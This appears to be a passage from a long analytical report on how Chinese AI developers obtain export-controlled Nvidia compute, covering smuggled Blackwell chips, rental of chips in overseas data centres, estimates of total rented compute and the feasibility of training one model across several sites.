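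In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* added technical evidence. A model starts as random numbers whose pattern depends on the type of chip used, and traces of that pattern survive in the finished weights. The traces in DeepSeek's V4-Flash match the B200 or B300, and those in V4-Pro match the GB200 or GB300. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed about 2,000 to 2,500 such chips for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000 chips. That fits The Information's "several thousand", though The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that the researchers are not confident in their chip counts.

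These traces make it very likely that DeepSeek used Blackwells, but they would be the same whether the chips were in Malaysia or Inner Mongolia. Nvidia sells the GB200 and GB300 mainly in 72-chip racks, whereas the smugglers described by The Information reportedly preferred eight-chip servers. That account fits V4-Flash better than V4-Pro. DeepSeek may have obtained racks through another channel or trained V4-Pro on rented chips abroad.

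If the official was right about Inner Mongolia, a capable laboratory overcame the engineering obstacles and ran thousands of smuggled chips as one cluster. A cluster of 5,000 of these chips, or about 12,500 H100e, could complete a training run of GPT-4's size in under two months, but one of Grok 4's size would take more than three and a half years.

The White House's accusation against Moonshot also concerns Blackwells. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used GB300s in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He gave no number for either, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

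### Could a state-backed buyer concentrate the flow?

A state-backed buyer would need 62,000 H100e for a nine-month training run of Grok 4's size, which is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled stock. Epoch AI puts the Supermicro channel alone at about 141,000 H100e, so one well-organised network could have supplied such a cluster if its brokers had served a single customer. Even at October's prices, the servers would cost about a quarter of what SpaceXAI spent on Colossus 2.

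The state also has advantages over private companies. According to The Standard, many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear US sanctions. Sanctions matter less to a public body with no foreign business. Reselling the chips is legal in China, so the government could order dealers to serve one buyer first. Public money has already gone into restricted hardware on a small scale. The Straits Times reports that a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency lent 90 million yuan to a company that described a GB200 server in its loan documents.

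The best argument against a large cluster of smuggled servers is that Beijing could get a larger one without smuggling. According to Tom's Hardware, about 600,000 H200s are reportedly stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government is withholding approval for large imports. They would be enough for nine simultaneous training runs of Grok 4's size, if each took nine months. Beijing has instead pushed companies towards domestic chips. Since it is turning away licensed H200s, it has little reason to pay several times the foreign price for smuggled B300s. The military is a possible exception, since it could not expect a US licence.

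Rich private companies had little reason to build such a cluster either. 方 reports a US rental rate of $7.19 an hour per B300. At that rate, renting 10,000 of them for 90 days would cost about $155 million, compared with $3.5 billion to buy them at Chinese street prices. Chinese customers may pay more than the US rate, but a company that could rent abroad would have needed a strong reason to buy.

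A large smuggled cluster would also be hard to keep secret. Supermicro and Megaspeed, the two largest alleged channels, both attracted investigators, and US officials have good reason to publicise a big cluster if they know of one. The largest smuggled cluster that officials or the press have specifically alleged is DeepSeek's, with several thousand chips. A cluster of that size probably exists, but probably not one of 62,000 H100e.

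If a larger cluster exists, its owner most likely bought the servers in 2025, when they cost a fraction of the current price and the Supermicro brokers allegedly moved $510 million worth in about three weeks.

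## How Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and at what scale

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad avoids most of the problems of a smuggled cluster. It doesn't pay a black-market markup, and someone else finds the power, connects the servers and gets them repaired with Nvidia's support. The chips stay abroad, so the company only has to send its data out and bring a trained model back.

### The owner, the landlord and the tenant

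A large rental usually involves a chain of companies. Nvidia sells chips to a server maker. A cloud provider buys the servers and runs them for its customers, often leasing space, power and cooling from a data-centre developer. The Chinese company is at the end of the chain, with a contract for a set number of chips for a set number of years.

The biggest known chain of this sort serves ByteDance in and around Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes Oracle, the American software and cloud company, as the provider in the middle. Oracle buys servers directly from the manufacturer Foxconn and puts them in leased buildings, because it builds none itself. One of its main landlords in Asia is DayOne, formerly the international arm of the Chinese data-centre operator GDS. ByteDance is Oracle's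 largest GPU customer and also DayOne's largest customer in its own right.

The contracts in such a chain have different lengths, which limits who can build a large site. Developers need seven to nine years to earn back the cost of a data centre and, since the AI boom began, have wanted tenants to commit for ten years or more. A neocloud's customers usually sign for two or three years and rarely for more than five. A small neocloud with a poor credit rating therefore has trouble financing a site of several hundred megawatts, whereas Oracle can sign a 15-year lease and carry the risk that its customer leaves after five. According to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), Chinese companies have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, which is longer than usual.

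The Chinese parent company seldom signs the lease. Nscale, a British neocloud, rents more than 2,000 B200s in Norway to Spring (SG), ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary. Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet Nscale's filings for a US stock-market listing did not directly mention ByteDance (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). Alibaba uses a Singaporean shell company to access chips in Malaysia owned by Megaspeed, the neocloud that BIS blacklisted in November 2026. A Cayman Islands entity ultimately owned by Alibaba controls the shell, according to documents that Bloomberg reviewed and The Next Web describes.

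Lawyers and companies widely considered such leases legal when the parties signed them, so hiding a crime does not explain the shell companies. They may exist because Nvidia and the server makers check who will use their chips, and naming a Chinese end user can delay a sale. Nvidia told Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*, that its operations, finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before it receives any products. Those teams check the provider, but the provider has to check its own tenants, and it earns money from each one it accepts.

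### Four suitcases of hard drives

Huang and Lin (2025), in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, reported that an unnamed Chinese developer rented servers in a Malaysian data centre through its Singaporean subsidiary in July 2024. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors audited end users more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to use a Malaysian entity instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

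Engineers in China then spent more than eight weeks optimising the data and adjusting the training program, because large changes would be hard to make once the data was abroad. In early March 2025 four of them flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. On the earlier trip they had packed all the drives in one suitcase, but this time they split them up to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. They loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers and later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

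Huang and Lin write that the drives contained 80 terabytes of data. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* interprets this as 80 terabytes per drive, or 4.8 petabytes across all 60. A total of 80 terabytes is much more plausible, since that is about 1.3 terabytes per drive, an ordinary size, and no hard disk on sale in 2025 held even 40 terabytes.

The engineers flew because they expected an internet transfer to take months. Sending 80 terabytes would take 74 days at 100 megabits a second, but about a week at a gigabit a second. Images and video probably made up most of the volume, since text takes up little space. The roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.1 come to only about 60 terabytes at four bytes each.

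The trained model is far smaller than the data, so the engineers could have sent it home over the internet. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which a gigabit connection could transfer in under two hours. A company with a faster connection could do everything from China except the on-site repairs, which the data center's technicians would handle.

Three hundred servers with eight chips each hold 2,400 chips, slightly more than the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. If the chips were H100s, they could do about a third of GPT-4's training compute in 90 days. A fairly ordinary AI company could rent this many chips in early 2025. The careful preparation mostly went into disguising the customer and avoiding a second trip.

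Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken local law. It also said servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions", according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

### By the hour, by the lease and by the building

In the smallest rentals, an individual or a company opens an account with a cloud provider and pays for a server by the hour. An early Financial Times report, summarised in TechRadar's *Banned Chinese firms are simply renting US cloud tech*, described Chinese AI groups that reached American chips this way through intermediaries. In August 2026 an H100 cost about $2.80 an hour on a one-year contract, so a server with eight of them cost roughly $540 a day, which is affordable for fine-tuning a model or running an experiment. Nobody can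 assemble a frontier cluster from such rentals, because the servers may be in different data halls and the provider can give them to another customer the following week.

A lease with a neocloud reserves a fixed block of servers on one network for several years. The known leases with Chinese customers range from a few hundred servers to about 15,000 chips. Huang and Lin report that in early 2025 a Beijing technology company took over a lease on 200 AI servers in Malaysia that the data centre had meant for an American cloud company. They also found a Malaysian investor who had put $5 million into a fund that buys servers to lease out. The fund's manager bought hundreds of servers after finding customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia.

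Such funds appeared because rent can quickly cover the price of the servers. Datasection, a Japanese marketing-technology company that moved into AI data centres, paid $272 million for servers containing 5,000 B200s, or about $54,000 a chip. It also disclosed a three-year contract with an unnamed customer at $3.09 per chip-hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. At that rate, the rent covers the price of the servers in about two years, and the third year's rent helps to cover the building, power, network and financing.

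In the largest arrangements, a provider devotes whole buildings to one customer. Chinese developers have long built data centres from prefabricated modules, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that DayOne took a site of nearly 100 megawatts from nothing to full operation in less than a year. Such a tenant can specify the chips and network when the provider orders them and doesn't have to share the cluster, so for training it has almost everything an owner would.

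Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* gives a more sceptical account of rental. It reports that Chinese developers are negotiating to rent Nvidia's next generation of chips in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and lists shared capacity, queues and limited freedom to customise the system as drawbacks. Insiders had told the Wall Street Journal that renting Blackwells was costly and awkward. These complaints apply well to hourly rental and small leases, but much less to a dedicated building. The article also says that a developer able to rent enough systems might train its models without much trouble.

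### ByteDance

ByteDance's main site with Oracle is the largest publicly reported rental arrangement with a Chinese company. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast in June 2025 that the site would reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year, and perhaps 2 gigawatts by 2028. Huang and Lin cite an estimate that all data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had a combined capacity of nearly 2 gigawatts at the time of the forecast.

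The site's computing power depends on which chips Oracle installed. If a fifth of 650 megawatts goes to cooling and other overheads, 520 megawatts remain for computing. That would power about 250,000 B200s or B300s at about 2,090 watts each, the equivalent of 625,000 H100s. If Oracle had installed only H100s, at 1,450 watts each, the site would have about 360,000 of them. The site opened in stages while Nvidia moved from one generation to the next, so its capacity is probably between 360,000 and 625,000 H100 equivalents, provided the forecast was right.

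Epoch AI lists DayOne's Nusajaya campus at about 280,000 H100e from January 2026. The campus is probably all or part of the site in the forecast, because it is in Johor and DayOne's two main customers are Oracle and ByteDance. If so, less than half of the forecast 625,000 H100e was running by that month. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected DayOne to have more than a gigawatt of committed power across all its sites by mid-2026, with about half of it in operation. A single site of 600 to 700 megawatts would therefore probably have needed buildings from other developers as well.

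Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that people in the industry widely believe most of Oracle's GPU capacity in Southeast Asia goes to ByteDance, but the actual share is uncertain. Oracle was also expanding in the region. According to Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025), it planned to be the only tenant on DayOne plots on the Indonesian island of Batam that could support at least 120 megawatts. That is enough to power about 46,000 B200s, but Bloomberg did not report who would use the capacity.

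In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian neocloud, on a second project, which was at an earlier stage. It would put about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing roughly 36,000 B200s, or about 72 per system. Aolani would buy the systems from Aivres, a server assembler, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion "if the plan goes through", according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

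Aolani was operating about $100 million of hardware, according to a company spokesperson quoted in w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). That would be about 1,400 chips at the price of the planned systems, or 2,900 at the $35,000 a chip that Greg Lui allegedly paid for H100 servers. Headlines that ByteDance had gained access to 36,000 Blackwells described a purchase plan about 12 to 25 times as large as what Aolani was running. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* adds that ByteDance was also in talks about capacity in Indonesia.

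### Tencent

Tencent's largest lease is also with Oracle. The Financial Times reported on 30 September 2026 that Tencent had agreed earlier in the year to rent about 100,000 advanced chips for five years. The lease costs about $7 billion, with some 30 percent upfront. The chips are in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report and that neither company responded to Reuters' questions. No report gives the countries, the start date or the number of chips at each site.

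The reports don't name the chip model either, but the price is the best clue. Seven billion dollars for 100,000 chips over five years comes to $1.60 per chip-hour. That is 43 percent less than the one-year price of an H100 in August and about half of what Datasection's customer pays for a B200. Tom's Hardware concludes that the price fits H100s or H200s bought in bulk better than Blackwells. Servers for 100,000 B200s would cost about $5.4 billion, leaving Oracle little to cover buildings, power and five years of financing. So 100,000 H100e is a better estimate than 250,000, the figure for 100,000 B200s.

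Tencent's earlier contract is better documented. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed to pay more than $1.2 billion to use Datasection's B200s through a third-party partner. Tan puts the number of chips at 15,000. Tencent had taken most of Datasection's first batch for three years, with optional extensions, according to a summary of the report on the trading platform Webull. A data centre outside Osaka was already running thousands of the chips for Tencent, according to a summary on MEXC, another trading platform.

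These figures are consistent. Running 15,000 chips for three years provides 394 million chip-hours, so $1.2 billion works out to about $3.04 per chip-hour, close to the $3.09 that Datasection disclosed for its unnamed customer. That customer is therefore probably Tencent or its partner.

### Alibaba, Moonshot and smaller tenants

There is no reliable count of the chips Alibaba rents abroad. SemiAnalysis calls Alibaba Megaspeed's primary customer (Nanos, Nishball and Patel, *MegaSpeed*). Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed, so on that count Alibaba could have been renting at most that many there, though other customers presumably had some of them. TechSpot reports that both Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in offshore clusters run by non-Chinese operators, and quotes a data-centre executive in Singapore who called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

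After the White House accused Moonshot of using GB300s in Thailand, the company discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwells from neoclouds with data centres in Europe. Moonshot would have used them to serve users rather than train models, according to Tom's Hardware. One proposal would have had Moonshot pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, because the neoclouds and their lenders feared a ban on such rentals. Nvidia had also begun to limit Chinese tenants by then. No source reports an agreement between Moonshot and a European neocloud.

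INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia to train systems for financial and scientific work. These are equivalent to about 5,750 H100s, enough for a training run of GPT-4's size in four months. Tan cites this as a reason to doubt the importance of rental, since such a cluster is large enough to fine-tune frontier models but has "orders of magnitude fewer" chips than a company needs to train a new one. That is true of today's largest runs, but INF Tech is a poor guide to what ByteDance can do, since ByteDance probably rents dozens of times as many chips.

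The table separates what was running from what companies had only planned or discussed.

| Tenant and provider | Place | Chips | Status | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Oracle | Johor and nearby | 280,000 H100e, if ByteDance uses the Nusajaya campus | Installed; user inferred | Training and other work |
| ByteDance, Oracle | Same | 360,000–625,000 H100e | Forecast for mid-2026 | Same |
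| ByteDance, Aolani | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | Planned; at most about 3,000 chips running in March 2026 | Research and development |
| ByteDance, Nscale | Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | In use | Not stated |
| Tencent, Oracle | Several sites in Southeast Asia | 100,000, probably H100s or H200s | Lease reported; number installed unknown | Language and image models |
| Tencent, Datasection | Japan | Up to 15,000 B200s | Thousands running in late 2025 | Not stated |
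| Alibaba, Megaspeed | Malaysia | Unknown, at most about 86,000 | In use before the blacklisting | Training |
| Moonshot, unnamed | Thailand | GB300s, number unknown | Alleged by the White House | Not stated |
| Moonshot, neoclouds | Europe | 8,000 or more Blackwells | Talks | Inference |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | In use in late 2025 | Training |

Several of these rows will change as construction continues. In November 2026 workers were still clearing a site the size of 117 football pitches about an hour's drive from Kuala Lumpur, where a Chinese company plans to use advanced Nvidia chips. Singapore researcher James Chai attributes the enormous size of the region's data centres to Chinese demand, as quoted in Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

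### How much Chinese companies rent in total

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives the widest published range, 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The two ends measure different quantities, so the range does not show the uncertainty in a single estimate. The lower figure adds up what journalists and researchers have reported Chinese companies to be renting. The upper figure is the number of chips that anyone in the world could rent commercially.

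King builds the upper figure by subtraction from Epoch AI's sales data.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold by US companies, 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | 16 million |
| Without chips that cloud providers set aside for US frontier laboratories | 11 million |
| After sorting the smaller buyers in Epoch AI's "Other" category | 9 million |

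King thinks Chinese companies probably rent about 670,000 H100e abroad, if reports of the deals are accurate. That is about 7 percent of everything available for rent. King's ceiling is 9 million H100e, which Chinese companies could reach only if no one outside China rented anything. The range is wide because no cloud provider publishes the Chinese share of its business. The four largest American cloud companies all declined to tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves firms headquartered in China.

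King's lower figure is not a strict minimum either, because it adds up reported deals, and several of the biggest reports describe plans rather than chips that are installed and running. The deals in the table that come with a number total about 540,000 H100e, counting Johor as 280,000 H100e and Tencent's Oracle chips as H100s. Only about 300,000 of those have reasonably good evidence of being installed, nearly all of them at Nusajaya. The total rises to just over a million if the Johor site met its forecast with the newest chips and Tencent's chips are B200s. Neither total includes Alibaba's chips.

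ChinaTalk's median of about 1.03 million H100e comes from a simulation with similar inputs. It uses ranges for the dedicated clusters of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, for data centres elsewhere, and for a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The Johor site is the biggest variable. The multiplier is close to a guess, and ChinaTalk says that Chinese use of neoclouds is the part researchers understand least. ChinaTalk's figure is similar to a total of the reported deals, but this isn't independent confirmation because both depend mostly on one site in Johor.

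Power capacity is another way to estimate the scale. Large Chinese cloud companies lease about 4 gigawatts of capacity abroad, which is expected to double by 2029, according to SemiAnalysis data summarised in ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). The 4 gigawatts are a sixth of the 24 gigawatts that *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts inside China. If a fifth of the power leased abroad went to overheads and the rest to AI chips, the capacity would run 2.2 million H100s, or enough B200s to equal 3.8 million H100s.

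But companies also use leased data centres for work other than AI. TikTok alone needs many ordinary servers abroad to store and deliver video, and companies lease buildings before they fill them. ChinaTalk's 1.03 million H100e would need 1.1 to 1.9 gigawatts, depending on the mix of chips, or between a quarter and a half of the total. That share is plausible, so the actual figure could be well above King's 670,000, but several million H100e is very unlikely.

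Rental inside the United States adds to the uncertainty. American companies could lawfully rent chips in the country to Chinese customers, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think ByteDance has a few large deals there, notably in Northern Virginia. Tan suspects that most Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere because the US government can more easily watch what they do in the United States.

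In November 2026, ChinaTalk gave a lower estimate, that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their computing power. This is a smaller share but not necessarily a smaller amount. If the stock inside China were still 1.8 million H100e, a fifth of the total would be only about 450,000. But Chinese companies had added domestic and smuggled chips since the stock was that size, so the rented amount is probably higher. Taken together, the evidence suggests that Chinese companies rented between 500,000 and 1.5 million H100e in 2026, most of it in Southeast Asia.

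### The largest sites and the three sizes of run

Rented chips are much more concentrated than smuggled ones, which makes them more useful for pretraining. The next table shows how long each site would take to complete the three sizes of run if one customer used the whole site at 35 percent utilisation. It counts a B200 or B300 as 2.5 H100e. Each time is 90 days multiplied by the number of H100s needed to finish the run in 90 days (7,400, 186,000 or 1.86 million), divided by the site's H100e. At Nusajaya, for example, a run of Grok 4's size would take about 60 days (90 × 186,000 ÷ 280,000).

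| Site | H100e | GPT-4's size (2 × 10²⁵) | Grok 4's size (5 × 10²⁶) | 5 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Oracle, as forecast, newest chips | 625,000 | 1 day | 27 days | 9 months |
| Nusajaya campus, early 2026 | 280,000 | 2 days | 2 months | 20 months |
| Tencent and Oracle, if all on one site | 100,000 | 7 days | 5.5 months | 4.6 years |
| ByteDance and Aolani, if built | 90,000 | 7 days | 6 months | 5 years |
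| Tencent and Datasection | 37,500 | 18 days | 15 months | 12 years |
| Moonshot's European talks | 20,000 | 33 days | 2.3 years | 23 years |
| INF Tech | 5,750 | 4 months | 8 years | 80 years |

Every site in the table could complete a run of GPT-4's size in four months or less. For a run of Grok 4's size, the practical limit is roughly nine months. Nusajaya could finish well within that limit, and it is the only site within the limit that outside observers have estimated is already installed. Aolani's cluster would also meet the limit if ByteDance's plan went ahead as reported.

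Only the Johor site, as forecast, could finish the 5 × 10²⁷ run within the time limit, and then only barely and under favourable assumptions. The run would take about 15 months if Oracle had filled the site with H100s, and 18 months if ByteDance could spare only half of the 625,000 H100e.

To use Nusajaya for a training run of Grok 4's size, ByteDance would need to control most of the chips, have them on one fast network, and be willing to set them aside for the run. It could fall somewhat short on all three, since even half of the campus would finish the run in four months.

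There is no direct evidence about the network at Nusajaya, but Oracle knows how to build one. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues tested Oracle's H100 and H200 clusters and found its Ethernet-based network very competitive with Nvidia's own version. Oracle also builds training clusters for OpenAI, and ByteDance can leave building the network to it.

The last condition is harder to judge. ByteDance runs more than a dozen AI apps, according to The Decoder, and needs chips to serve their users as well as to train models. The Financial Times reports that Chinese companies use leased capacity in Southeast Asia especially for training, which suggests that much of the site is available for that purpose. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people will still be reluctant to give its best cluster to one run for months.

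ChinaTalk also objects that latency, the delay in sending data over a distance, probably prevents Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training. This seems mistaken when the chips are all at one site, because in pretraining they exchange results with one another inside the cluster, and the engineers in Beijing only send instructions and read progress reports. A delay of a tenth of a second on the connection to Beijing does not slow the run. A reader commenting on the article made the same point and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. Those limits mainly affect companies that want to train on their users' data, and matter much less for pretraining on public text.

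Renting also remains far cheaper than smuggling at this scale. A run of Grok 4's size takes about 400 million H100-hours, which would cost about $640 million at Tencent's reported rate and $1.1 billion at the one-year market rate. The 3,100 smuggled B300 servers that could do the same run in nine months would cost $8.7 billion at October's street price. This comparison slightly understates the cost of renting, because a tenant has to sign for years, not just for one run, but the tenant can use the cluster for other work for the rest of the lease.

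Latency would matter if a developer had to combine several sites, as Tencent might. Its 100,000 Oracle chips could finish a run of Grok 4's size in five and a half months if they were all in one place. If they were split equally among four data centres, each group of 25,000 would need 22 months to finish the run on its own.

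## Whether one training run can be split across several sites

Tencent's rented chips are in several data centres, and smuggled chips belong to many buyers. If a developer could combine chips at several sites in one pretraining run, the total number of chips would matter more and the size of the largest site less. Known methods can do this over links that a company could plausibly get, but nobody has published a multi-site run over ordinary long-distance links that comes near the frontier.

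### Averaging after every step

Ordinary pretraining uses copies of the model that average their corrections after every step. These copies can be split between two data centres without changing the arithmetic, so the model comes out just as good, but the chips wait longer at each step.

The distance between sites adds little to the time they spend waiting for each other's data. Light in a fibre covers a kilometre in about 5 microseconds, so a signal crosses 4,800 kilometres in 24 milliseconds, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* By comparison, each training step for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took six seconds. The amount of data the sites have to exchange matters far more than the distance.

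A model with one trillion parameters, about 1.5 times the size of DeepSeek's V3, produces 2 terabytes of corrections at 16 bits each. If two sites share the run, each sends the other 2 terabytes at every synchronisation. With more sites in a ring, each site sends more, but never more than twice as much. The table shows how long one exchange between two sites takes.

| What each site sends | Size | 100 gigabits a second | 10 terabits a second |
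|---|---|---|---|
| All corrections, 16 bits each | 2,000 GB | 160 s | 1.6 s |
| All corrections, 4 bits each | 500 GB | 40 s | 0.4 s |
| The largest 1 in 64, 2 bits each plus position | 27 GB | 2.2 s | 0.02 s |

Over the slower link, a pause of 160 seconds after each six-second step would make the run about 28 times as long. Over the faster link, the run would take about a quarter longer without compression, but that link's ten terabits a second is a twentieth of the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

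### Campuses joined by dedicated fibre

American companies already use the synchronous method between buildings and are preparing to use it between regions. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and that Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has said it wants a network for "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions".

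Epoch AI also considered an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt run split across 23 American sites to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. The sites would be joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, with links carrying 6,000 terabits a second, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one big campus, which is simpler to run, until they cannot get enough power in one place.

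To train a trillion-parameter model across two sites, keeping each data exchange to 5 percent of a six-second training step, the sites would need a connection of about 53 terabits a second. In Epoch AI's design, one pair of fibres carries about 51. A company with two sites in the same region could therefore train on both almost as if they were one, if it could lay or lease a single fibre pair and buy the equipment for each end. Epoch AI puts the cost of burying fibre at $53,000 a kilometre, so a 50-kilometre connection would cost less than $3 million to install. A link between Malaysia and Japan would instead need a large share of a submarine cable.

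### Averaging less often

A developer without such a link can let the sites work alone for longer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, set out the method that most later work builds on. DiLoCo stands for distributed low-communication training, and it works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own data for a number of steps, often 30, without contacting the others.
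3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, which gives the total change it has made.
4. The sites average these changes.
5. An "outer" optimiser applies the average to the starting weights as though it were one large correction, and carries over some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site then starts again from the result.

At six seconds a step, the thirty steps between exchanges take three minutes. Over the 100-gigabit link, a full 16-bit exchange would still add 89 percent to the length of the run, but a 4-bit exchange would add 22 percent and the sparse exchange in the last row of the table about 1 percent. Later versions avoid most of the remaining delay by dividing the model into pieces, 24 in Google's experiments, and sending one piece at each step while the chips go on computing. At 4 bits, the trillion-parameter model would then need a steady 28 gigabits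 a second.

The result differs from ordinary training because the sites' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that more local steps make this worse, since the averaged change points less and less in the direction that tightly synchronised training would have taken. More sites also make it worse. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared the method with ordinary training on the same amount of data. With eight copies, the model's prediction error was 3.9 percent higher at 35 million parameters but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, it was slightly lower than in ordinary training at 2.4 billion, and it stayed lower in tests at 4 and 10 billion.

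Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) expresses these results as equivalent cuts in training compute. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5, and extending the same curve to 10,000 sites gives a factor of 6. On that curve, two sites need about 1.15 times the compute of one to reach the same quality, and four sites about 1.3 times. These penalties may be too high for large models, since the quality gap between split and single-site training shrinks as models grow. They are also extrapolated from models hundreds of times smaller than a trillion parameters.

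Compression also has a limit. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that sending 4 bits per value instead of 16 raised the error by 0.09 percent, while sending 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. Other developers make 2 bits work by storing what the compression dropped and adding it to the next exchange.

### The runs so far

According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), the largest run of this kind by March 2026 trained a 72-billion-parameter model of the same name over the internet. Up to 20 contributors took part at a time, each with at least eight B200s. They exchanged their changes to the model every 30 steps, using the sparse compression from the table. In each round, the chips computed for 20 minutes and communication took about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time.

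Lidin and colleagues assume download speeds of at most 500 megabits a second, which does not fit the rest of that account. At their compression ratio, a contributor has to fetch about 37 gigabytes from the other 19, which would take ten minutes at that speed. Either the limit applied to each GPU or the links were faster than stated. A commercial data centre would have a much faster connection anyway.

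The table includes INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, for comparison. Its training compute figure comes from Epoch AI, and the others are calculated with the same rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Participants | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers of 8 H100s | 6 × 10²² | Similar to a 1.5-billion-parameter model with similar compute |
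| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | Approved contributors | 3 × 10²³ | Poor; 24% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25% |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 at a time | 5 × 10²³ | Close to Llama 2 70B |
| Google, 2026 | 12 billion | 8 groups in 4 US regions | Unknown | Matched ordinary training in tests up to 9 billion |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330, mostly with consumer GPUs | 3 × 10²² | Within "a small margin" of ordinary training |

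Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. This result is less impressive than it looks because Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing training text. Covenant-72B also scored clearly lower than Llama 2 on three of the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran.

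Google's experiment is better evidence of what a company with proper data centres could do. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with ordinary synchronisation on the same links. In the quality comparison, Google's method had an average benchmark score of 64.1 percent, against 64.4 percent for ordinary training. Google's system also keeps training when a site fails or falls behind, because the other sites don't wait for it.

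All of these runs are very small compared with frontier runs. Covenant-72B used about a fortieth of GPT-4's training compute and a thousandth of Grok 4's. If every contributor had the minimum eight B200s, the whole network amounted to 400 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of the largest decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but doubts that decentralised runs will catch up this decade.

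The paper argues that volunteers and small companies cannot gather enough chips for frontier-scale training, but predicts that bandwidth will be manageable even at that scale. A Chinese company that rents 100,000 chips has enough of them, but perhaps not in one place.

### Reinforcement learning

Splitting reinforcement learning is much easier because the developer can keep the part that updates the model on one cluster and have other sites generate the model's attempts at tasks. Each of those other sites needs fast links only among the few servers that hold a copy of the model.

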